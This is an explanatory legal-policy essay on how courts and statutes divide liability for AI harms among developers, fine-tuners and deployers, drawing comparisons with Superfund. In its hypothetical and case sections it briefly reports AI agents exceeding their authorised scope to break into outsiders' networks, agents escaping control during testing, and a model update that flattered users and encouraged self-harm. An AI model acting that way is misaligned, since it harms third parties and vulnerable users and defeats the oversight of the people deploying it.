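# Who Pays When an AI Model Causes Harm: Dividing Liability among Model Developers, Fine-Tuners and Deployers

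## The model chain and the legal terms

AI liability law determines who must compensate people harmed by AI systems. In the United States, most of it comes from tort law, the rules on compensation for harmful acts, which judges and state legislatures have developed largely case by case. Assigning liability is fairly simple when one firm makes and sells a product, but AI products often pass through several firms: one trains a general-purpose model, another retrains it, and a third builds it into a service. When the service harms someone, a court needs a way to divide the damages among the firms and a rule for when one of them cannot pay. One proposal borrows that rule from Superfund (formally CERCLA), a 1980 US law that makes parties connected with a contaminated site pay for its cleanup. Under Superfund, any one responsible party can be held liable for the entire cleanup cost without proof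 of fault.

### Three firms and an outsider

Three invented firms illustrate the model chain. Developer A trains a base model, a general-purpose model that others adapt, and trains it to refuse dangerous requests, such as breaking into a computer. A publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Fine-tuner B weakens the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on extra data, because B's customers are security testers who find the refusals a nuisance. Deployer C licenses B's version and builds it into an agent, a program that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own. C sells the agent to companies that want their networks tested. On one job, the agent goes beyond the customer's network and wrecks the systems of an outsider, a company that has no dealings with A, B or C. The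 outsider loses $10 million.

The example is plausible. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) uses almost the same chain, plus a fourth company that supplies training data, and also describes a real break-in. An operator had switched off the safeguards on a cybersecurity agent to measure its raw ability, and over four and a half days the agent used stolen credentials to get into an unaffiliated company. In the break-in, a single operator removed the safeguards and ran the agent. In the example, two different firms do those things, and neither of them trained the model.

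A controls the training data, the refusals and the tests before release. It knows the model's weaknesses but has little idea how others will use it. B controls the retraining and knows which refusals it weakened. As Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, B can do this without knowing how A built the model, and without A knowing that B exists. C chooses the tools, the customers and the limits on what the agent can reach, so it knows the setting best, but it may not know what B removed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture. Firms withhold information for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when the components are combined.

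Revenue is divided just as unevenly. A gave the weights away and earns nothing on B's copy, though it may benefit indirectly through reputation or paid services built on the same model. B collects modest licence fees, and C collects subscriptions.

### Open weights and access through an interface

A could instead have kept the weights on its own servers and sold access through an interface (usually an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive answers). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to full publication of weights, data and code. The most important distinction for liability is whether others use the model on the developer's machines or download it.

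A developer that hosts its model can monitor how customers use it, limit their usage, investigate abuse, cut someone off, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

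After publishing a model, A can still learn something about how it is misused. It can look at adapted versions that others post in public, or infer likely abuse from what people try on comparable hosted models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes both among its indirect methods. Hosting sites can also take a dangerous model down, which deters casual users but does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Still, nearly all the useful steps A can take come before release: choosing the training data, making the refusals harder to strip out, trying to strip them out itself, or releasing the model in stages.

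Through an interface, A bills for use, so it can also add the expected cost of accidents to its fee. In one version of the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the provider is liable for accidents and may easily pass that liability on to downstream firms through higher access fees. A can also make B and C sign a contract that forbids weakening the refusals or requires insurance. If A instead offers the model as a free download, it has no fee to raise. It can attach a licence, as Meta does with its Llama models, but a licence is weak protection against a firm that A has never heard of.

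Even with the interface, B might weaken the refusals through A's own fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of such tampering used this kind of service. But A would then hold the altered model on its own servers and could inspect or delete it.

### Why the loss has no single author

A gave the model the ability to break into a network, B's changes removed its refusal to do so, and C supplied the setting. If any one of these had been missing, the outsider would not have lost $10 million. Under the usual legal test, a defendant's conduct is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. All three firms meet this test, which does not rank them.

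A can reply that if it had published nothing, B would have downloaded a rival's model. This is an argument about what policy writers call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models already pose. The argument has some force for a single developer. But every developer of a comparable model could make it, and if courts accepted it from all of them, no developer would count as having supplied the ability.

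It is also hard to separate A's contribution from B's. Under product law's component parts doctrine, a parts supplier is liable for the finished product only if the part itself was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in the fitting. This works for a valve in a boiler, because an engineer can remove the valve and inspect it. Wang and colleagues argue that the doctrine fails for fine-tuned models, since further training changes the model itself and nobody can divide the result back into its original components. That is slightly too strong for published weights, because an expert can download A's original, give it the same task and see whether it refuses. This comparison would show that B's change mattered, but not how much of the $10 million A should pay.

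Foreseeability favours A. Courts ordinarily limit liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated, and they are reluctant to blame the makers of general tools with many lawful uses, such as telephones. Wang and colleagues would not excuse developers on this ground, partly because developers keep the ability to control the systems they release. That is true of a model behind an interface, but A cannot control weights on B's hard drive.

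Hilbert would grade responsibility by how specifically each party's choices shaped the harmful output, and would lower the developer's share where someone downstream removes the guardrails from a model accessed through an interface. Under that approach, B and C would probably bear larger shares than A. The example uses equal thirds, $3.33 million each, to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Who is liable, and for how much

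A court has to decide which firms are liable before it can decide how much the outsider may collect from each. There are two main standards for deciding whether a firm is liable.

**Negligence** makes a firm liable only if it took less than reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed it a duty, breached that duty and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. If the outsider proves this against B and C, but A's testing and safeguards were reasonable, A owes nothing, and because B is bankrupt, only C can pay. If all three were careless, each has a share of $3.33 million. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue, but the example assumes that the court allows the outsider's claim.

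**Strict liability** makes a firm liable for harm it caused, even if it was careful. A would still owe its $3.33 million share if its testing were the best in the industry. In the familiar version, which covers defective products, the plaintiff must prove the defect but not that anyone was careless.

The rest depends on how the law treats multiple liable parties. The table assumes that all three firms are liable in equal shares and that B pays nothing. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

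| Rule | How it works | A bears | C bears | Outsider bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Each party owes only its own share | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Joint and several liability | The outsider can collect the whole loss from any liable party; here it picks A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with contribution | A, having paid, claims against C, and the two split B's share | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, with an indemnity clause | C had agreed by contract to cover A's liability | 0 | 10 | 0 |
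| Exclusive liability on C | The law places everything on C and frees the rest | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Exclusive liability on B | The law places everything on B and frees the rest | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When a firm cannot pay its share of the damages, the victim absorbs that share under several liability, and the other defendants absorb it under joint and several liability. American states differ on which rule they use, and the American Law Institute, a body that drafts influential summaries of US law, lays out five alternative schemes for harm caused by more than one wrongdoer. Some are hybrids, in which the rule depends on the defendant's percentage of responsibility or on the type of damages. According to a note to H2O's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, part of an open series of legal casebooks, "joint" and "several" have had contradictory meanings in different jurisdictions, so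 the definitions in the table matter.

**Contribution** is a claim that a party who has paid damages can bring against others who are also liable. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), the California Court of Appeal decided how to divide the share of a party that was insolvent. A jury had awarded a couple $1.5 million and put 10 percent of the fault on a hospital, 40 percent on a doctor named Lurie and 50 percent on another doctor, Schlossman, who then filed for bankruptcy. The hospital had paid $500,000 and Lurie $1 million. Lurie wanted to split Schlossman's $750,000 equally with the hospital, but the court divided it one to four, in proportion to their fault. The hospital's total came to $300,000 and Lurie's to $1.2 million, twice their original shares, so Lurie owed the hospital $200,000.

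Without such a rule, A could recover only C's own third and would bear the remaining $6.67 million. It would also have to pay first and then sue at its own expense. The law firm Kennedys, in *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, notes that defendants whose responsibility seems nominal are often surprised to owe the full judgment. California has narrowed its rule since the hospital's case, but only for non-economic damages such as pain and suffering, so the old rule would still cover a financial loss like the outsider's.

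An **indemnity clause** shifts the loss by contract, but it binds only the firms that signed it. The outsider can still sue A, and A must then collect from C. The clause is also worth no more than what the firm that gave it can pay, so a promise from B to cover A would now be worthless.

B is **judgment-proof**, meaning it has too few assets to pay what a court awards. Bankruptcy is the extreme case, but a firm with $1 million in assets is also judgment-proof against a $10 million claim. Because it can lose no more than $1 million, it has the same amount at stake whether the harm is $1 million or $100 million.

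All of this applies only to harm that cannot be divided. **Divisible harm** is harm that a court can split among its causes on a reasonable basis, so that each party pays only for its part. If $2 million of the outsider's loss came from a separate leak on C's own servers, unrelated to the model, C alone would owe that $2 million, and the rules in the table would apply to the other $8 million.

### Two tests for a rule

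One reason to prefer one liability rule over another is whether the outsider gets paid. Economists also consider how the rule affects behaviour before anything goes wrong. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) separates two aspects of behaviour that both matter for the model chain: the level of care, or how carefully people carry on a risky activity, and the level of activity, or how much of it they carry on.

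The first test is whether a rule makes each party take the precautions that cost less than the expected harm they prevent. A can check whether its refusals survive retraining, B can leave in place the refusals its customers do not need removed, and C can block the agent from every network but the customer's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows Shavell in assigning liability to whoever can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties can each reduce it, a rule that leaves one of them without liability encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. Making C alone liable is simple, but it gives A and B no legal reason to take precautions.

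The second test is whether worthwhile models still get built and released under the rule. A model is worthwhile if its benefits exceed its costs, including the harm that remains after sensible precautions, so a rule should discourage releases that fail this standard. Open weights let poorer organisations build on systems they could not afford to train, let outside researchers look for flaws, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Most of that value goes to people who pay A nothing. If a rule makes A pay because B is bankrupt, A bears the liability without collecting those benefits or being able to recall the weights, and its surest way to avoid that liability is not to publish.

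## Who pays now: court cases and statutes

If the outsider sued today, the result would depend heavily on where it sued. American courts have said little about how to divide a loss among the firms that develop, fine-tune and deploy a model, and the case that came closest to testing the question ended in a settlement before trial.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. He became withdrawn over the following months and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

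In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's theory that Google, which did not run the app, had supplied what the app was made from. Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left that November. In May 2023 Google began providing their new company with cloud computing and specialised chips in exchange for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model and rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

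Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and a supplier of services. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the claim that Google was a component maker to proceed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so she decided only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved her account.

Florida's version of the component parts doctrine lets a plaintiff hold a supplier liable in two ways. The first is to show that the supplier's part was defective and caused the harm. The second is to show that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and that the integration created the defect that caused the harm, even if the part itself was sound.

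On a point that matters to people who publish AI research, Conway reasoned that Google had supplied no component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She relied on a case in which generic drug makers had copied brand-name companies' labels, and the court refused to treat the labels as parts that the brand-name companies had supplied. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the product would not have existed without Google's chips. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which a maker of car seats had designed them jointly with the car company, and the court thought that was too little to count as substantial participation.

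Developer A is more exposed to liability than a firm whose ideas others copy, because B downloaded A's weights and C's agent now contains them. But A gave B no help, so the second route seems unavailable. The outsider would have to show that the model was already defective when A published it.

Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies also survived dismissal. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the other firm's wrongdoing, not just a careless failure to notice it. Conway found the allegation of knowledge plausible because Google employees had studied the dangers of the company's conversational models. The claim also requires substantial assistance, and generic services open to everyone do not qualify. Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies. A free download goes to everyone on the same terms, so this claim would be of little use to the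 outsider.

Google disputed the ruling. A spokesperson told ABC7 News, in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". No jury ever weighed that denial, so as precedent the case amounts to one trial judge's reading of one complaint. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The two companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court papers disclosed no terms, so outsiders cannot tell how Google and Character Technologies divided any payment, or whether Google paid anything.

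### When the buyer changes the part

The component parts doctrine protects suppliers because they usually cannot know or control what a buyer will build. Suppliers have even more protection when the buyer alters the part. Under section 402A of the American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Torts* (1965), which many states still follow, strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change after the seller sold it. Suppliers of general-purpose materials for medical implants won many suits on similar reasoning, because they had sold a sound material that someone else made into a dangerous device.

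A would make the same argument, because B removed the refusals. Assuming a free download counts as a sale, the outsider has two replies. The first is that B's change was foreseeable. Courts in many states hold a manufacturer responsible for foreseeable alterations, such as a factory owner taking an awkward safety guard off a machine, at least where a better design would have made the guard harder to remove. The second is that a model whose refusals are easy to remove was already defective when A released it.

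Both replies raise the same factual question of whether A could have made the refusals harder to remove at a reasonable cost. If no developer knows how to do that, A probably wins, since courts usually ask a plaintiff alleging a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A then owes nothing, however large the loss, and the outsider can pursue only C.

### Firms that built and ran the system themselves

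Courts have had less difficulty assigning liability where one company controls the whole chain. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that its search engine writes above the ordinary results. An overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under shifting names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Search engines in Germany have long been protected when they merely list what others publish, but the court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), drawing on the written judgment, reports that the court refused because the overviews are in Google's own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave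 people harmed by invented statements with no remedy.

Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The German broadcaster DW reported that the court rejected this because the overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. The order is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awards the publishers no damages. Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

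A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar conclusion about a deployer in 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost (collected in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). C could expect the same result if it blamed its agent.

California's suit against OpenAI also concerns a single firm. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 autonomous agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days while OpenAI was testing experimental models. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it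 lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them and tested these models in an environment with known flaws.

According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI said that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. The suit is less than three weeks old and rests on allegations. Bonta relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. He asks for court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution of improperly obtained money, and penalties of $2,500 per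 violation for each defendant. He does not ask for damages for a hacked company, which would need its own lawsuit, so even a complete win for the state would not show how to compensate an outsider. The court also will not have to divide liability, because OpenAI trained the models, removed the safeguards and ran the test.

### Colorado's joint and several clause

Colorado's legislature has debated how to divide liability between developers and deployers more openly than any other American lawmaking body, and it has tried two answers. Both concern software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells tools for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling suggests that sellers of such software might be liable.

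In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers of certain AI systems to guard against discrimination. Businesses called it unworkable, and in August 2025 the governor put it on the agenda of a special session. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who had written the law, proposed a replacement with fewer disclosure duties and a new liability clause. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) made a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law "facilitated by" the deployer's use of the system. The clause expressly overrode the state's general rule of several liability.

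A developer could avoid liability only by proving three things: the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse; the developer had taken all reasonable steps, including contractual ones, to prevent that misuse; and the developer either had specifically ruled out the misuse in its disclosures or neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen it.

A committee then added an exemption for open systems. Under the amended text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), the whole law would not apply to a developer who distributed all the components it had developed on terms that let anyone freely use, study, modify and share them. This would have freed many publishers of open models from the clause. A developer whose licence forbade certain uses might not have qualified. The exemption could therefore have discouraged publishers of weights from adopting licence terms against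 stripping safeguards, one of the few precautions open to them.

On Sunday 24 August Rodriguez replaced the liability clause during debate on the Senate floor. The new version dropped the developer's defence for misuse and stated when the developer would be jointly liable in the first place, for violations of discrimination or consumer-protection law. The conditions appear in The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, from a news site that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce publishes. Any one of them was enough:

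- the deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose;
- the deployer used it in a manner the developer intended or reasonably anticipated;
- the deployer's own data and judgment had not materially altered the output.

A firm that paid could claim contribution, and the court would set each firm's percentage of fault.

Rodriguez defended the clause before a committee, saying that a deployer accused of discrimination may not know much about the system it bought. Without the clause, he said, people would sue deployers over bias that came from the developer's system. He asked Adams Price, a technology executive, whether a developer should be liable if its AI is used unmodified, as intended, and causes harm. Price answered that someone should be liable, but not both parties, since a developer has no relationship with the consumer.

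Business groups said that developers make no hiring decisions and cannot see the customer data needed to judge whether a decision was discriminatory. They also feared that employers would shift their own responsibility onto software vendors. The state's chief data officer worried that the government could itself be liable as a user of vendors' systems. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *ACTION ALERT* (2025), a call to lobby senators, objected that a business 5 percent at fault could have to pay 100 percent of the damages.

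That is true, but it leaves out contribution. If a rejected job applicant wins $300,000 and collects it all from a developer 5 percent at fault, the developer can recover $285,000 from the employer. It bears the whole $300,000 only if the employer cannot pay. The Chamber also warned that Colorado would be the only state with such a system. No other state had put the rule in an AI statute, but many apply joint and several liability in at least some ordinary accident cases.

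The deal failed within a day. Rodriguez withdrew the amendment to keep negotiating, found that the bill would probably not pass, and on Monday rewrote it to only delay the 2024 law from February to the end of June 2026. The Senate passed the delay by 32 votes to 2, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor, took her name off the bill. She said technology companies had told the sponsors that liability was "the non-starter".

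### What Colorado passed in 2026

The compromise, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May. It replaces the 2024 law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

Its liability section provides that a developer or deployer may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws when a covered system influenced the decision, and that the court must divide liability between them according to their relative fault. The section creates no joint and several liability, "except to the extent permitted under existing law". A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A contract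 between developer and deployer is void to the extent that it makes one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions.

If the developer in the $300,000 example were 30 percent at fault and the employer 70 percent, and the employer were bankrupt, the developer would owe the applicant the full $300,000 under the August 2025 clause. Under the new law, the developer would owe $90,000 and the applicant would lose the other $210,000, unless existing discrimination law let the applicant collect in full. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) accurately summarises the section as creating no joint and several liability, but a plaintiff could still use the exception to argue that the older statutes already provide it.

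Industry got the limit on intended uses and the division by fault, which address the complaint that developers would pay for decisions they neither made nor saw. Rodriguez got a statute that names developers as possible defendants. The ban on indemnities also serves his purpose, because a large vendor can no longer use its standard contract to pass the cost of a biased system to a small employer. However, a developer may still enforce an indemnity if it supplied the required documentation and the deployer used the system outside its intended uses. Firms may also buy insurance.

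Colorado's act does not help the outsider in the example, because its liability section applies only to discrimination claims and its definition of a consequential decision excludes cybersecurity work. The act also gives private plaintiffs no new right to sue and leaves product liability law unchanged. Colorado has therefore settled how to divide one kind of AI loss, in cases where the victim usually knows which company turned them down.

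### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further. Its 1985 directive on defective products already held firms jointly and severally liable, without proof of fault, when more than one was liable for the same damage. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A directive binds governments, so a victim generally cannot rely on it directly against a private firm. If a country has not written the new directive into its law by 9 December 2026, victims there depend on its older law until it does.

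The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. As Blycha and colleagues note, a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

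Several firms can be liable at once. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component if the component was added within the product maker's control and made the product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable. Liability is joint and several, so the victim can recover the full amount from any of these firms, and a firm that pays can seek contribution from the others. No contract can limit what the victim recovers, but firms can agree on how to divide the loss among themselves. For example, a small software company can have a business customer waive its right to recover from the company.

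A component maker such as A is not liable if the defect came from the design of the product into which someone else put the component, or from that manufacturer's instructions. A can also argue that the defect probably did not exist when the model went on the market, which is the European version of the argument that B changed the part.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. This exemption suits a volunteer or a university better than a technology company, because under the directive a firm can supply a product commercially without charging for it. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may well fall outside the exemption. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the victim is still protected, because the manufacturer is liable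 for the software's defects. However, it cannot share the cost with the software's maker. If A were exempt, C would be in that position.

The outsider could still recover nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Suppose the attack also wiped family photographs from the home computers of the outsider's customers. Those customers could recover their whole loss from C, or from A if A were not exempt. The outsider would have to rely on national negligence law for its $10 million. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

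### When a modifier becomes the developer

All these rules depend on whether a party such as B has only used A's product or has made a new one. Lawmakers have used two kinds of test. One is based on how the modification changed the product's use or risk, and the other on how much computing power the modifier used.

The directive uses the first kind. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. If product safety rules set a threshold for a substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a hazard. B clearly increased a hazard by removing the refusals, but it is less clear whether A foresaw the change. Awkwardly, a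 more thorough assessment by A is more likely to list this change as foreseen, which would weaken the case for treating B as the manufacturer. Even if B counts as the manufacturer, A is not automatically released, and both can be liable for the same damage.

Colorado's test for who counts as a developer depends only on a system's use. A person who intentionally and substantially modifies a system so that it becomes a covered decision system counts as its developer. The earlier developer stops counting as one when an unaffiliated person changes what the system is intended, documented or marketed to do. Anyone whose component ends up in a covered system without their actual knowledge is also not a developer, which protects most publishers of general-purpose weights. But a fine-tuner can cause serious harm without changing a system's use. If one trains a vendor's hiring model further on an employer's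 biased past decisions, it is still a hiring model, so the vendor legally remains a developer, though a court could reduce the vendor's share when it divides the fault.

Tests based on computing power are easier to apply. The EU's AI Act, which imposes fines but does not itself award compensation, places regulatory duties on providers of general-purpose models. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said that a modifier would become such a provider if its modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If developer A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuner B would need more than 10²⁵ to meet this test. Ten hours of fine-tuning on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one part in 200,000 of the threshold.

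California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the same kind of measure with a fixed threshold. It would have required developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. A fine-tuner would have become the responsible developer only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified copies. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was deploying them in a high-risk setting.

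| Rule | What makes the modifier responsible | B, which cheaply removes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | An unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type that adds risk | Possibly, and A may be liable too |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A change in the system's intended use | Outside the law; a retrained hiring model would count only if its use changed |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | More than a third of the original training compute | No |
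| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million | No; A would have stayed responsible |

A compute threshold on its own is a poor guide for dividing losses. It was designed to decide who should write documentation and run tests, and exempting small adaptations makes sense for that purpose. But removing safeguards takes little compute, so it counts as a minor change even though it is dangerous.

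### California's AB 316 and the bills in Congress

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers A, B and C. The bar was introduced because under existing law a defendant might claim that the system's independence absolved them, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. According to the same analysis, defendants may still raise other defences and present evidence of comparative fault. So A could not blame the agent but could still blame B, and the statute does not decide how much of the $10 million each party owes.

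The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. It would hold a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

The Trump administration wants to limit what states can do to developers. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress agreed, and courts applied the ban to damages as well as fines, A could defend itself against the outsider's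 claim by blaming the conduct of B and C. The outsider could then collect only from C.

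## How Superfund liability works

Colorado's withdrawn clause would have made a solvent firm pay a bankrupt partner's share of a loss. Companies connected with polluted land have faced the same risk since the early 1980s. Congress passed Superfund in 1980 after severe contamination came to light at places such as Love Canal in New York. The law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a site and bill the responsible parties, or order them to do the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), Congress defined those parties broadly so that taxpayers, who had no part in the pollution, would not bear the cost.

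### What triggers liability

Four things must be true before anyone owes money, according to EPA's *Superfund Liability*. A hazardous substance must be present at a facility. There must be a release, meaning that some of it has escaped into the environment, or a threat of one. Someone must have spent money on the cleanup or be going to. And the defendant must belong to one of four classes:

- current owners and operators of the facility;
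- those who owned or operated it when the disposal took place;
- "arrangers", who arranged for the disposal, treatment or transport of the substance, typically the factories that produced the waste;
- transporters who chose the site where they took it.

A company that buys a polluted factory is liable as its current owner, even if all the pollution happened before the purchase, unless an exemption applies. Governments can be liable too, including federal agencies for their own bases and laboratories. Under the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *Bestfoods*, a parent company is not automatically liable for a subsidiary's site. The law excludes some pollution, most notably crude oil and petroleum products, which other statutes cover.

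EPA's *What kind of liability is there for polluters under Superfund?* explains that the government need only show that waste of the same type as the defendant's was found at a site with a release or threatened release. It does not have to prove that the defendant's own waste escaped. This is much easier than meeting the usual test of causation.

### Strict, joint and several, and retroactive

The section of the law that creates liability uses none of these three terms. Courts inferred them from the law's history and from its reference to the liability standard in the Clean Water Act.

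Liability is strict, so following the industry standards of the day is no defence. Liability is joint and several only when the harm is indivisible. EPA may pursue all, some or only one of the parties at a site, and it usually picks those that contributed most and can afford to pay.

Superfund liability is retroactive, so a company can owe money for waste it dumped before the law took effect on 11 December 1980, even if the dumping was legal. Retroactive liability raises money for cleanup, but it could not have made companies more careful before the law existed. Damages for harm to natural resources are an exception and cover only releases after that date.

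The defences are narrow. A defendant escapes liability if an act of God, an act of war or a third party was the sole cause of the release. The third-party defence also requires that the defendant had no contractual relationship with the third party, handled the substance with due care, and took precautions against what the third party might foreseeably do.

Liable parties owe the costs of cleanup, damages for harm to natural resources such as a fishery, and the costs of certain public health studies. They do not owe compensation to people made ill by the pollution, who must sue under state law, though the Superfund statute adjusts the deadlines for such suits. Superfund would not cover the outsider's $10 million in wrecked systems and lost business, because that is also a private loss. A court applying the rule to AI would have to estimate such losses instead of adding up a cleanup contractor's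 invoices.

### Orders, settlements and contribution

EPA usually tries to negotiate a settlement first. If that fails, it can order a party to do the work, or do the work itself and sue for the cost. Under the statute, a party that ignores an order can face fines of up to $25,000 a day and punitive damages of up to three times what the government spent as a result. A party that obeys and can later prove it was not liable gets its money back from the government.

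When one party sues another for contribution, the court divides the cost using whatever "equitable factors" it thinks appropriate. Judges commonly consider how much waste each party sent, how toxic it was and how careful the party had been. Care is no defence against EPA, but it can reduce what a company ends up paying if the other parties are solvent.

A party that settles with the government is immune from contribution claims over whatever the settlement covers. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the settlement reduces everyone else's liability by the amount paid, which may be less than the settling party's fair share. Suppose three companies are equally responsible for a $10 million cleanup, or $3.33 million each. The first settles for $2 million, and the third is bankrupt. The second now owes $8 million and cannot recover anything from the first. Of the $4.67 million it pays beyond its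 own share, $3.33 million is the bankrupt company's share and $1.33 million is the discount the government gave the first company.

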